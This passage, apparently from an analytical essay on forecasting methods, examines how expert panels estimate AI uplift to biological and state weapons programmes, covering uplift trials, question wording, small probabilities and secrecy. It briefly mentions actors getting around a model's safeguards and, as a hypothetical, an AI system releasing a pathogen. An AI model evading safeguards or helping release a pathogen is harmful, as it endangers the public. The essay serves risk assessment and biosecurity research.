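The size of the fall is also plausible. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in laboratory success therefore slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. The panel had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and learned that 5% had, which is also about a fivefold difference. If this had lowered the forecast by the same factor, the median would have fallen to about 0.13%. A smaller fall makes sense if forecasters expected newer models to do better by 2028.

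Less encouragingly, people who had been more wrong about the trial did not lower their outbreak forecasts more often, although they had more to learn from it. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 most accurate forecasters, and 6 of them (40%) lowered their forecasts, as did 20 of the other 50 (also 40%). With only 15 people in one group, the comparison could miss a real difference, and it ignores how much each person changed their forecast.

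### Separating the trial's effect from the panel's

The second set of answers was also notably closer together. Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial's result and the other forecasts both contributed. Everyone saw the two together, so the study can't separate their effects. Some of the narrowing may have had another cause, since three months had passed and no control group answered again without new information.

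Splitting the participants into four groups would have separated these explanations. One group would have seen only the trial's result, one only the other forecasts, one both and one neither. With 65 people, each group would have had only about 16 members, but researchers could still have compared the roughly 32 people who saw the result with the 33 who didn't. If answers had converged as much in the group that saw only forecasts as in the group that saw both, the trial's result would not have been needed to explain the agreement. A simpler option would have been to show everyone the result and the other forecasts one at a time, in random order, and ask for a new forecast after each.

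The study may already contain some of the necessary data, because the first survey asked people how their outbreak forecasts would change with different trial results. Suppose someone said in advance that a success rate near 5% would lead her to answer 0.05%. If she then gave that answer, she followed her plan, but if she answered 0.2%, the panel's median, the other forecasts probably influenced her. Like the checks on a panel's recorded reasons, this check requires individual answers from both rounds.

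Agreement among the forecasts for the next trial is especially easy to misread. The returning forecasters' median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and the middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. This range shows how much their best guesses differed, not the range of results they considered likely. In a group of 77, five successes is the only result within it, and even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, a repeat would produce exactly five less than one time in five.

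### Too slow on tests, too fast at the bench

Experts made the opposite mistake about written tests, underestimating how soon AI would do well on them. The 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, treated matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test as hypothetical, though AI systems could already do it. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the best model's score on the text-only part of that test rose more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025. By then, OpenAI's o3 scored twice as well as expert virologists. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's researchers notes that o3 beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties.

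Beginners also gain much more from AI on written and computer tasks than on laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners eight sets of written and computer tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study used many of the same models as Active Site's laboratory trial, where the pooled estimate was about 1.4. The two figures measure different things, and Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned participants in only one of their two groups, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

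The belief that written tests and laboratory work draw on much the same ability could have produced both of the experts' errors. An expert who believed this might expect AI to improve gradually at both, and would then be surprised by how fast it improved on tests and how little this helped beginners in the laboratory. Nobody has tested whether the forecasters reasoned this way. If they did, averaging more forecasts would not have removed either error.

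An organiser can't fix these errors with a single correction, because they run in opposite directions. Experts were too slow to foresee AI's test scores, but an organiser who raised their laboratory forecasts to compensate would have made those forecasts worse. Lowering every forecast after the trial could be just as mistaken.

The 7% forecast for 2026 might turn out to be an example. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND. One core task began with choosing materials, which participants could do at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 people as having requested the right materials. But many had requested several options, and only 29 used a combination and method in their last attempt that could have worked. Of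 those, 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who choose well may also be better at lab work. Still, it suggests that wrong advice explains some of the disappointing result, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If the forecasters took the trial as evidence that beginners lack practical skill, they may all have made a new error by expecting too little from better models.

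### Other trials with known answers

A panel needs test questions that will soon be answered, and uplift trials can supply them. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on 12 questions about the Active Site trial. The 15 most accurate people included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their median outbreak forecast was 0.18% before they learned the trial's result and 0.10% afterwards, so giving them more weight would have lowered the panel's estimate.

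Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on these questions would be risky. All 12 questions were about the same trial, so someone who expected beginners to fail would do well on most of them. If a person's errors on any two questions had a correlation of 0.5, the 12 would provide only about as much information as two independent questions. Several trials with different participants and tasks would be a much better test than more questions about one trial.

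The trials published since late 2025 vary a lot in how useful they would be for checking forecasts. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues had ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with bench experience, attempt a common laboratory procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed it, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Each person also changes a group's completion rate by 20 percentage points, so the result can hardly distinguish a good forecast from a bad one. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before, which would also give forecasters more outcomes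 to predict.

Gupta and colleagues had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had been written with AI. The results confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans. Predicting which of the four domains would show uplift would have been a useful test of whether a panel could distinguish between them. But the trial's results are themselves based on expert judgement, so if experts generally overrate plans that read well, a panel with the same weakness would look accurate.

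Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. A repeat would be valuable because the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks is mixed, as the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) points out. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the organisation is committed to repeating the trial. A repeat could also test the second round of forecasts properly. The organisers would collect forecasts, let the panel exchange reasons, collect forecasts again and only then announce the result, so that both rounds could be scored.

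### From beginners to state programmes

An expert who predicted these trials perfectly may not be able to predict how much AI would help states, because beginners and state scientists face different obstacles. In the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Beginners often can't spot such answers. A trained scientist is more likely to notice the mistake and ask a better question, so the same model might help her more, or it might help her less because she already knows most of what it can tell her. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, which would matter to a state that has good chemists or engineers but few people with weapons experience.

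The trial also left out much of what a state programme has to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did separate tasks without combining them into a complete project. If a programme loses most of its time building facilities or waiting for material, the trial provides no evidence on whether AI would shorten those delays.

Success within eight weeks is also the wrong measure for an organisation that can keep trying for years. The six days that AI saved on the easiest task might be the most relevant result for a state, since that result at least measures time. But the participants were beginners learning a routine skill, and a state programme can hire people who already have it.

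Active Site suggests extending its method to PhD students. A trial that gave experienced scientists an unfamiliar problem, and measured how long they took with and without AI, would be more relevant to the question about states. It would also provide test questions in the right unit, time. A panel could forecast the time saved, exchange reasons, forecast again and check whether the second forecasts were more accurate. The organisers would still have to assume that panellists who forecast this trial well would also forecast well for a programme whose problems they can't see.

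## How the wording of an uplift question changes the answer

The wording of a question can change a panel's answer far more than a round of discussion does. In SaferAI's malware workshop, discussion never moved the five experts' average by more than four percentage points. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked college graduates about human extinction, their median answer fell by a factor of several hundred thousand.

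### What to measure

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems reached certain capabilities. The second figure is five times the first, or 1.2 percentage points higher. Both descriptions are correct, but a minister who hears only "five times" will probably worry more than one who hears "about one percentage point". The ratio leaves out how small the risk was to begin with, while the difference leaves out AI's four-fifths share of the new risk. An increase of 1.2 points also means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

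Experts can agree on how many times AI multiplies a risk but disagree on how many percentage points it adds. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that AI could raise the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The median answers from 11 reviewers went from 0.1% to 0.6%. Both estimates imply that AI multiplies the risk six or seven times, but the reviewers' increase in percentage points was about 40% smaller. The nuclear survey by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, shows a larger gap. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Tripling would add ten points to the median expert's forecast of 5%, but only two points to the median superforecaster's 1%. The safest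 course is to ask for the risk with and without AI, and to publish both answers.

Words are easier to misread than either kind of number. Williams and colleagues write that US military chiefs gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success, but President Kennedy was told it had "a fair chance" and reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. They also cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. The word "substantially" in Anthropic's 2025 threshold for state programmes is similarly vague, so a panel's vote on whether uplift is "substantial" may reflect how its members interpret the word rather than how much uplift they expect.

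The question should also be about the outcome the decision depends on. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when they knew the probability of winds above 20 knots and far more when they knew the probability of winds below 20 knots, although either probability can be worked out from the other.

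For a state programme, whose chance of success may already be high, time is usually a better measure, but the wording can still be ambiguous. If AI makes a 60-month programme "25% faster", an expert who applies the 25% to the pace of work will expect it to finish in 48 months (60 divided by 1.25), while one who applies it to the calendar will expect 45. Asking how many calendar months AI would save on the whole programme, with staff and budget unchanged, avoids this confusion.

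Organisers can ask about time by dividing the possible values into bands and collecting a probability for each, which is what most forecasting tournaments do, according to *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. They can instead ask directly for quantiles, such as the number of months at which the expert sees a 10% chance that the saving will be smaller. The organiser has to choose the boundaries of the bands, and experts can infer from a top band labelled "more than 12 months" that the organiser considers 12 months a lot. The four-step question has no such boundaries.

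### Without AI, but with what else?

Suppose the government's team had forgotten to tell its six invented experts that the programme would take 60 months without AI. Suppose also that the experts agree on everything in this table:

| What the programme has | Time to finish | Months saved by having the AI system as well |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff and library | 72 months | 15 |
| The same, plus the internet | 64 months | 7 |
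| The same, plus hired specialists | 60 months | 3 |
| All of the above, plus the AI system | 57 months | |

One expert assumes the programme would otherwise have no outside tools and answers 15 months. Another assumes it would have the internet and answers 7, and a third assumes a funded team with hired specialists and answers 3. Their answers differ only because they interpret "without AI" differently. The mean, 8.3 months, isn't the right answer for any of the three baselines.

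A second round with only numerical feedback could make this misunderstanding much harder to find. If the experts who wrote 15 and 3 both moved to the median of 7, the panel would seem to agree. In a discussion, the facilitator can expose the misunderstanding by asking each expert how long the programme would take without the AI system. The answers would be 72, 64 and 60 months. The questionnaire could also ask from the start for the times with and without the AI system and leave the subtraction to the analyst.

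Experts in SaferAI's workshop also answered with slightly different assumptions, even though they all received the same 25% baseline. They asked how strong the victim's defences were, how well the average gang could use a language model and how long the gang had to succeed. Murray and colleagues noticed the differences and concluded that organisers need to describe scenarios in much more detail. A baseline figure doesn't specify what the actor is like, which affects how much AI can add.

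The team also has to decide whether the AI system is added to the specialists or replaces them. A system that does the same work as the specialists may save little time in a programme that already employs them, but a lot in one that can't hire any.

The answer also depends on how much work the actor has already done. Gupta and colleagues distinguish "generative" uplift, where a model helps someone write a plan from scratch, from "revisionist" uplift, where it helps improve an existing plan. A state with years of work behind it is closer to the revisionist case. To measure revisionist uplift, they had people write plans without the model on one day and revise them with it on another, then compared the two versions. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so part of any improvement could have come from having another day to think. An expert who estimates how much AI would improve an existing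 programme can make the same mistake by crediting AI with progress the programme would have made anyway.

### A model, a score or an ability

An uplift question also has to specify the AI system. The simplest way is to name a real model, because the experts can try it. But the panel's answer becomes outdated as soon as a better model appears, and experts who have used the model a lot may judge it differently from those who have only read about it.

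SaferAI tied its question to a test instead, so that the answers would stay usable for new models. Participants still wanted to know whether the model could solve the hacking puzzle every time or had done so once, and whether it needed several attempts. They also pointed out that some puzzles take people a long time because they are tedious rather than difficult.

Organisers can also describe the system by what it lets people do, as Righetti does with his ten-point rise in the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory work. But finding out whether a real system meets that condition requires an expensive trial.

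With all three kinds of condition, experts need to know whether the actor can use the system's full capabilities. Murray and colleagues told their experts to assume that the gang could, either by getting around the model's safeguards or by obtaining the model itself. Without such an instruction, one expert may lower her estimate because the model would refuse to help, while another may ignore refusals.

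### Seeing a score and causing an ability

An expert can read the question "If an AI system passes this test by 2028, how likely is an epidemic that year?" in two ways. She may imagine learning that a system has passed, or she may imagine that someone gives the world a system with this ability while everything else stays as it would have been. The answers can differ a lot, because under the first reading she can also infer that AI in general has probably advanced quickly, that several companies probably have similar systems, and that other tools that affect the risk have probably improved.

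An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and the annual risk is 1% if progress is fast and 0.2% if it is slow. A system passes the test in 90% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, but passing has no effect on the risk. An expert who learns that a system has passed should then estimate

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 0.92%

If she learns that no system has passed, her estimate should be 0.28%. If she learns that one has passed, it should be more than three times as high, even though the tested ability does nothing. A government that mistook this difference for the effect of the ability might block the system without gaining any safety.

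Real forecasts can mix the two readings. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) discusses a study in which people worried about AI said that a war between major powers would greatly change their estimates of AI risk. In the interview, Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, offered two explanations, only the first of which is an effect of war on AI risk. War might increase the risk by speeding up investment in AI, or it might reveal that the world is less stable than people had thought.

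The nuclear survey has the same ambiguity. Its median expert thought that a crisis communications network among all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 25%. States that agree to build such a network are probably on better terms already, so an expert who imagined learning that it exists should lower her estimate of the risk more than one who considered only its effects. Williams and colleagues describe the figures as changes in risk "conditional on policy implementation", which fits either reading.

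Someone watching for danger signs needs the first kind of answer, because all the information in a score is useful for prediction, while someone deciding whether to release or restrict a system needs the second. To make the first reading clear, the organisers can ask experts to "suppose you learn that" a system has passed. For the second, they can write "suppose a state gains access to this system, and its budget, staff and aims stay the same".

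### One estimate or a chain of steps

An organiser can ask for one overall estimate or divide the problem into steps. If there are five steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If AI raises the chance at each step to 0.6, the overall chance rises to about 0.08. An expert might call the ten-point increase at each step modest, even though it makes the overall chance about two and a half times as high.

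Errors compound in the same way. If the true chance at each of five steps is 0.5 and the panel says 0.6 every time, it will overestimate the overall chance by a factor of about 2.5. Independent errors of the same size, some too high and some too low, would partly cancel, and the overall estimate would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing a question into steps therefore helps less when the experts share a bias, such as a tendency to overrate AI.

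Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes success at all the earlier steps. Suppose half of all programmes are well run and have a 0.9 chance at every step, while the other half are badly run and have a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.5, and multiplying five of these gives 0.03. But well-run programmes complete all five steps 59% of the time and badly run ones almost never do, so the true overall chance is about 0.30, nearly ten times as high. Programmes that complete the first step are mostly the well-run ones, so the correct chance for the second step is 0.82, not 0.5. SaferAI told its experts to assume that the gang had already succeeded at the earlier steps, but an expert can easily forget this by the fifth question and picture an average gang again.

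McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to build such dependence into the questions. Experts draw up a tree of linked questions, in which the answer to one changes the probabilities of later answers. A panel could use a tree to say, for instance, that AI helps much more at a later stage if the programme has good engineers. But each branch adds questions, and the experts' time is limited.

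The probability of success is a better measure for a lone attacker, who may get only one try, than for a state, which can repeat a failed step. If each try takes the state six months and has a 0.5 chance of success, a step needs two tries on average, so five steps in a row take 60 months. With a 0.6 chance, a step needs about 1.7 tries and the programme takes 50 months. The same improvement multiplied the lone attacker's chance by two and a half, but it saves the state about a sixth of its time, and less if some steps can run side by side.

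Righetti's model chains together six parts, including how many people have the relevant training, how many of them would try, and how likely someone is to stop them. This lets a reader see that the estimate depends partly on an assumption that AI would double the share of science graduates who try, and reject that assumption while keeping the rest. The final estimate of 1.0% a year is still very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%.

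No experiment seems to have compared the accuracy of divided and undivided uplift questions, so it makes sense to ask both kinds, as Righetti did with his reviewers. If an expert's estimates for the steps multiply to 3% but her overall estimate is 20%, the facilitator can ask her why. She may have thought of a route that the steps leave out, or not realised how quickly the product shrinks.

### Very small probabilities

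The survey of college graduates was part of the Forecasting Research Institute's work on its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 912 graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and 2% that AI would be the cause. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute asked for the chances in the form "1 in X" and showed ten examples, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

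The answers differ by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, far too much to dismiss as noise. But the follow-up introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples together, so it can't show which was responsible. People may think of percentages as running from 1 to 99 and rarely consider 0.0001%, or the examples may have anchored them on very unlikely events. An experiment could test these explanations separately by giving some people the same examples as percentages, and others the "1 in X" format with only common events. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, or repeated the original comparison with experts. Superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, would probably be less affected, as would specialists who already had a figure in mind. An expert who has never put a number on a secret programme might be nearly as easy to influence as the graduates.

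Advice on probability formats is mixed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that for chances below 1%, frequencies such as 3 in 1,000 may be more useful than percentages with decimals. It warns against comparing "1 in X" figures, because some people think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. By this advice, the epidemic forecasts would be better written as 3 in 1,000 and 15 in 1,000 than as 1 in 333 and 1 in 67. But *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* cites a 2009 study by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency.

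Those findings are about people who read probabilities, and experts who have to produce them may need something else. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), experts on oesophageal cancer disliked marking their estimates on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, because it gave them little to go by. Frequencies didn't solve the problem, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and the experts found it difficult or impossible to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of features. Weapons experts would find it at least as hard to picture a thousand secret programmes.

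According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023), people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but overestimate it once someone asks them to think about it, so putting the question to a panel may raise its estimate. The institute planned to test whether it helps to ask if a risk is higher or lower than that of a familiar event, such as a lightning strike. A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then for a figure within it. A year later, in his interview with Rodriguez, Karger still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

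*The Improbability Scale* proposes a measure that would suit such steps. It counts powers of ten, so 1 in 1,000 scores 3 and 1 in a million scores 6. A fivefold increase in risk lowers the score by 0.7, whether the risk starts at 0.3% or at 1 in a million. The scale also comes with comparison events, which need to be worded as carefully as the question itself. For example, it puts the yearly chance of being struck by lightning at about 1 in 250,000, while the institute's 1 in 300,000 was the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. An expert asked only whether a risk is "higher than lightning" could have either of these in mind, or something else.

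A baseline figure can act as an anchor too. On the two easiest puzzles in SaferAI's workshop, eight of the 14 first answers were between 25% and 30%, and none were below 25%. Answers of 25.1% and 25.5% make sense only as small adjustments to the 25% that the organisers had supplied. The experts may have been right that easy puzzles show little uplift, but they all saw the same figure, so the study can't show how much it influenced them. The organisers could have tested this by giving half of a larger panel a baseline of 15% and comparing the changes from the baseline as well as the final answers.

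### Rewriting a vague question

"How much would advanced AI help a state weapons programme?" is the kind of question an official might send to the team. Experts could answer it in months, in money or with the word "considerably". The team can fix one choice at a time:

| Question | What experts could still read differently |
|---|---|
| How much would advanced AI help a state weapons programme? | Nearly everything |
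| How many calendar months would advanced AI save a state weapons programme? | What the state already has, and when the programme counts as finished |
| How many would it save a state with a funded team, hired specialists and the internet, which would otherwise need 60 months to get its first usable weapon? | Which AI system, and whether the state can use it fully |
| How many would it save that state if it had unrestricted use of a system that does a specialist's desk work? | Whether anything else changes as well, and how good the specialist is |

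A version that settles these points could read:

> A state has started a programme to build a type of weapon it has never had. It has a funded team, hired specialists, the internet and every AI tool that was free to the public on 1 January 2026. With these, its armed forces would accept the first weapon into service after 60 months. Suppose that on the first day the state also gains unrestricted use of an AI system that can do any desk work a specialist with ten years' experience could finish in a week, as well as the specialist would. The state's staff, budget and aims stay the same, and no other country has the system. How many calendar months earlier or later would its armed forces accept the first weapon into service?

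Each expert answers in the four-step format. The words "or later" let her answer that the AI system would delay the programme. She then divides the 60 months among a few broad stages, notes which overlap, and marks where the AI system would save time. Two experts who both answer 6 months may expect the saving in different stages, and the facilitator can start the discussion with that difference.

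The 60 months is an assumption, not a forecast. An expert who thinks a real programme would take twice as long should still answer for a 60-month one and explain her objection in her written reasons, so the others can consider it before the second round.

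## What secrecy does to feedback and discussion

The rewritten question asks each expert to mark the stages where the AI system would save time and to put any objections in writing. The experts best able to answer are often not free to do so, because what they know about where a real programme lost years may come from classified records, or they may think it unwise to write it down.

An expert who shares classified information with people who have no security clearance can go to prison. Giving the whole panel clearances solves this legal problem but doesn't remove information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm, whether or not it is secret. For example, a list of the points where weapons programmes get stuck, with notes on how an AI system could help at each, would be useful to a weapons maker even if the panel had compiled it from library books.

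Weapons panels also depend more than most on members sharing their reasons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident reports, while biology has no comparable record because almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated modern attack. A biological panel will therefore probably miss a mistake that all its members share unless somebody offers an argument the others hadn't considered.

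Panelists can often make an argument without revealing the secret behind it. Suppose the production engineer on the invented panel got her point about waiting for material from a classified file. She can still make the point without naming the material or the country. But the other panelists can't check it, so they have to decide whether to trust her, and an argument accepted on trust influences a panel much as rank does in an open meeting. A superforecaster who questions the experts, as in the method of Murray and colleagues, would need a clearance to find out how the engineer knows.

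Numerical estimates can also reveal secret information. If an analyst known to follow one country's programme answers 24 months with a range of 23 to 25, other panellists may guess that she has seen a schedule.

### The pathogen questions in the 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters, made forecasts and then discussed them in teams, which wrote up their best arguments. The institute kept some questions out of this process because the organisers feared that discussion and written reasons might produce hazardous information, as Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* These questions were about the likelihood that a natural or engineered pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Participants answered them only with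 numbers, in one survey before the tournament and another after it.

A less extreme question, about a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, stayed in the main tournament. These are the final median forecasts for engineered pathogens by 2100:

| Outcome | Discussed in teams? | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies | Yes | 4% | 10.25% |
| At least 10% dies | No | 0.8% | 3% |
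| Extinction | No | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts' forecast was about 2.6 times the superforecasters' on the question they discussed, and a hundred times theirs on extinction. The smaller ratio isn't evidence that discussion brought the groups together, because ratios can be larger when probabilities are tiny. Discussing the other questions probably wouldn't have produced agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters moved the other side much in four months of discussion.

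More seriously, nobody could find out why the groups disagreed. Dividing the medians gives a rough clue. The experts' figures imply that about one in three catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity would lead to extinction, while the superforecasters' imply about one in 80. The groups therefore seem to disagree much more about whether anyone would survive such a catastrophe than about whether one will happen. A facilitator would have started with the question of survival, but arguing it properly means discussing how a pathogen could kill nearly everyone, which the organisers didn't want people to write down.

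The experts' answers also seem inconsistent. They gave engineered catastrophes a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but their median forecast for biological weapons attacks that kill over 100,000 people by 2050 was lower, at zero. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their answers, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The catastrophe question also covers another 50 years. A sentence of explanation from each expert might have shown why they answered this way.

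Forecasts on the excluded questions still changed between the surveys. The superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly, and the same was true among people who answered both surveys. The superforecasters may have picked up arguments from related questions, become more used to very small probabilities or reconsidered on their own. Without their reasons, nobody can tell whether they learned anything. The experts' figure is especially fragile because only seven of the 14 completed the second survey, so the median is one person's answer.

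The institute may have been more cautious than it needed to be. On the remaining questions, one team recorded a disagreement about how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus, and another team recorded one about whether someone who had such a virus would manage to use it. These records help an organiser but not a weapons maker. Discussion of the excluded questions might have stayed at the same general level, but the organisers couldn't guarantee that with 169 people writing.

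### Recognising people by what they know

Delphi hides panellists' names, but in a small field people can sometimes recognise each other by their arguments. If only one panellist has inspected a weapons plant, everyone will know who wrote the comment about what inspectors find there. The others may then defer to her, or she may leave the comment out because she expects them to recognise her. There seems to be no published study of how often panellists identify each other from their comments.

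Williams describes the tournament's 14 biorisk experts by job and specialty, and the list includes one professor, one synthetic biologist and one bioengineer. Someone who knows the field might be able to guess who they are from these descriptions alone. In the comments on Williams's post, a reader asked for more about the experts' backgrounds, suspecting that the institute had recruited people who were unusually worried about extreme risks. The institute agreed that it probably had, but declined to give institutions or roles because it had promised confidentiality. Protecting the experts' identities made it harder for readers to judge whether the panel was a fair sample.

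Published interviews show what former weapons scientists can add to the documents. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed veterans of the US and Soviet biological weapons programmes, including technicians, managers and administrators. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says the main barrier was access to knowledge. Much of this knowledge is tacit, which means people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes, equipment and buildings aren't enough without the accumulated experience of the people who worked there.

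Some of what veterans know is fairly safe to share. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that management, the organisation of work and the social environment can speed a programme up or hold it back. A veteran could tell a panel that two departments lost a year because they weren't allowed to talk to each other. That contains no technical detail, but it might change everyone's estimate of how much an AI system would help.

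She also finds that covert programmes restrict how knowledge spreads among their own staff, so a veteran may know one department well and the rest only by rumour. This is a good reason to invite technicians and managers as well as senior scientists, and to ask each mainly about the stages they saw.

Veterans may also share errors. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, so anyone who worked in it at 25 is now over 80. Even the youngest people who worked in the Soviet programme are approaching 60. All of them learned the work in large state organisations, long before today's AI systems. If AI makes hands-on experience less important, they could all underestimate uplift. They may also overrate how hard their own skills are to replace, which would also lower their estimates. Bialik suspected security experts of the opposite bias, toward overstating threats.

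*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* predicts that practical understanding of AI systems will become more widespread. But first-hand knowledge of past weapons programmes is becoming rarer, so interviews recorded now could help later panels.

### Four ways to run the second round

An open panel lets outsiders check most of its work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, has all its data online, so anyone can recalculate the results, although some of the 272 experts remain anonymous and many of the paper's authors were also on the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute could likewise score 38 of its tournament's 172 questions once their answers were known, including some on bioweapons, as it reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A panel that handles secrets has to give up some of this openness, and how much depends on the design:

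| Design | What the experts see between rounds | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | Estimates and ranges | The question, the estimates from each round and the arithmetic | Why anyone changed their answer |
| Screened reasons | Estimates, and reasons that a cleared facilitator has edited | The same, plus the edited reasons | That the editing was fair |
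| Cleared panel that publishes only its aggregate | Everything the members may discuss | The question and the final figure | The evidence, the reasons and the arithmetic |
| Parallel open and cleared panels | Public reasons on one panel, secret ones as well on the other | All the open panel's work, and how far apart the two results are | Why the cleared panel's answer differs |

Sharing only numbers is the safest design, but in Zurich it produced agreement with hardly any gain in accuracy. An organiser can improve it by also asking for information that reveals little. Each expert could state the baseline she assumed and, if she changed her answer, tick a box to say whether she had misread the question, learned something new or deferred to the others. This would catch many misunderstandings without anyone describing a weapon.

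Delphi organisers already remove names from the reasons panellists give, so a facilitator with a security clearance could also remove secret or hazardous details. Rewriting the reasons in her own words would hide phrases and anecdotes that might identify a panellist. No published weapons panel seems to have worked this way.

The nearest example is a group of organisations that test AI systems' biological abilities, described in NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*. The group keeps its membership list private and reviews its written work before circulating it. Members may repeat what they hear but not say who said it. They may discuss only public information, so nobody has to rework secret information into a form they can share. The rules also forbid members from using anonymity to justify sharing restricted material. Any anonymous panel needs the same rule, because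 removing a speaker's name does not protect the secrets they reveal.

A facilitator who screens reasons has a lot of influence on the panel. If she passes on the arguments for estimates of 2 and 3 months but has to withhold the argument for 24 months, the panel will probably lower its estimate. Each expert should therefore approve the edited version of her own reasons. The report could also include how many reasons were withheld and whether they mostly supported higher or lower estimates.

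Panel members with clearances can question each other properly, but outsiders may learn very little. RAND's 1951 panel is an extreme case, since the public waited 12 years for an edited account.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that others could misuse, held something like a second Delphi round with security-cleared members in 2012, though it voted in a meeting and wasn't a Delphi panel. In late 2011 it had recommended removing details from two papers on bird flu before publication. After the authors revised the papers, the board met again in private, considered unpublished data and heard a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other after further revision.

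The board also published both sides' reasons. The majority thought the disputed paper would not enable misuse in the near term, and the minority thought it would. Readers can see from this that the members disagreed about a question of fact after reading the same papers. The vote alone could equally have meant that they agreed on the danger but valued the benefits differently.

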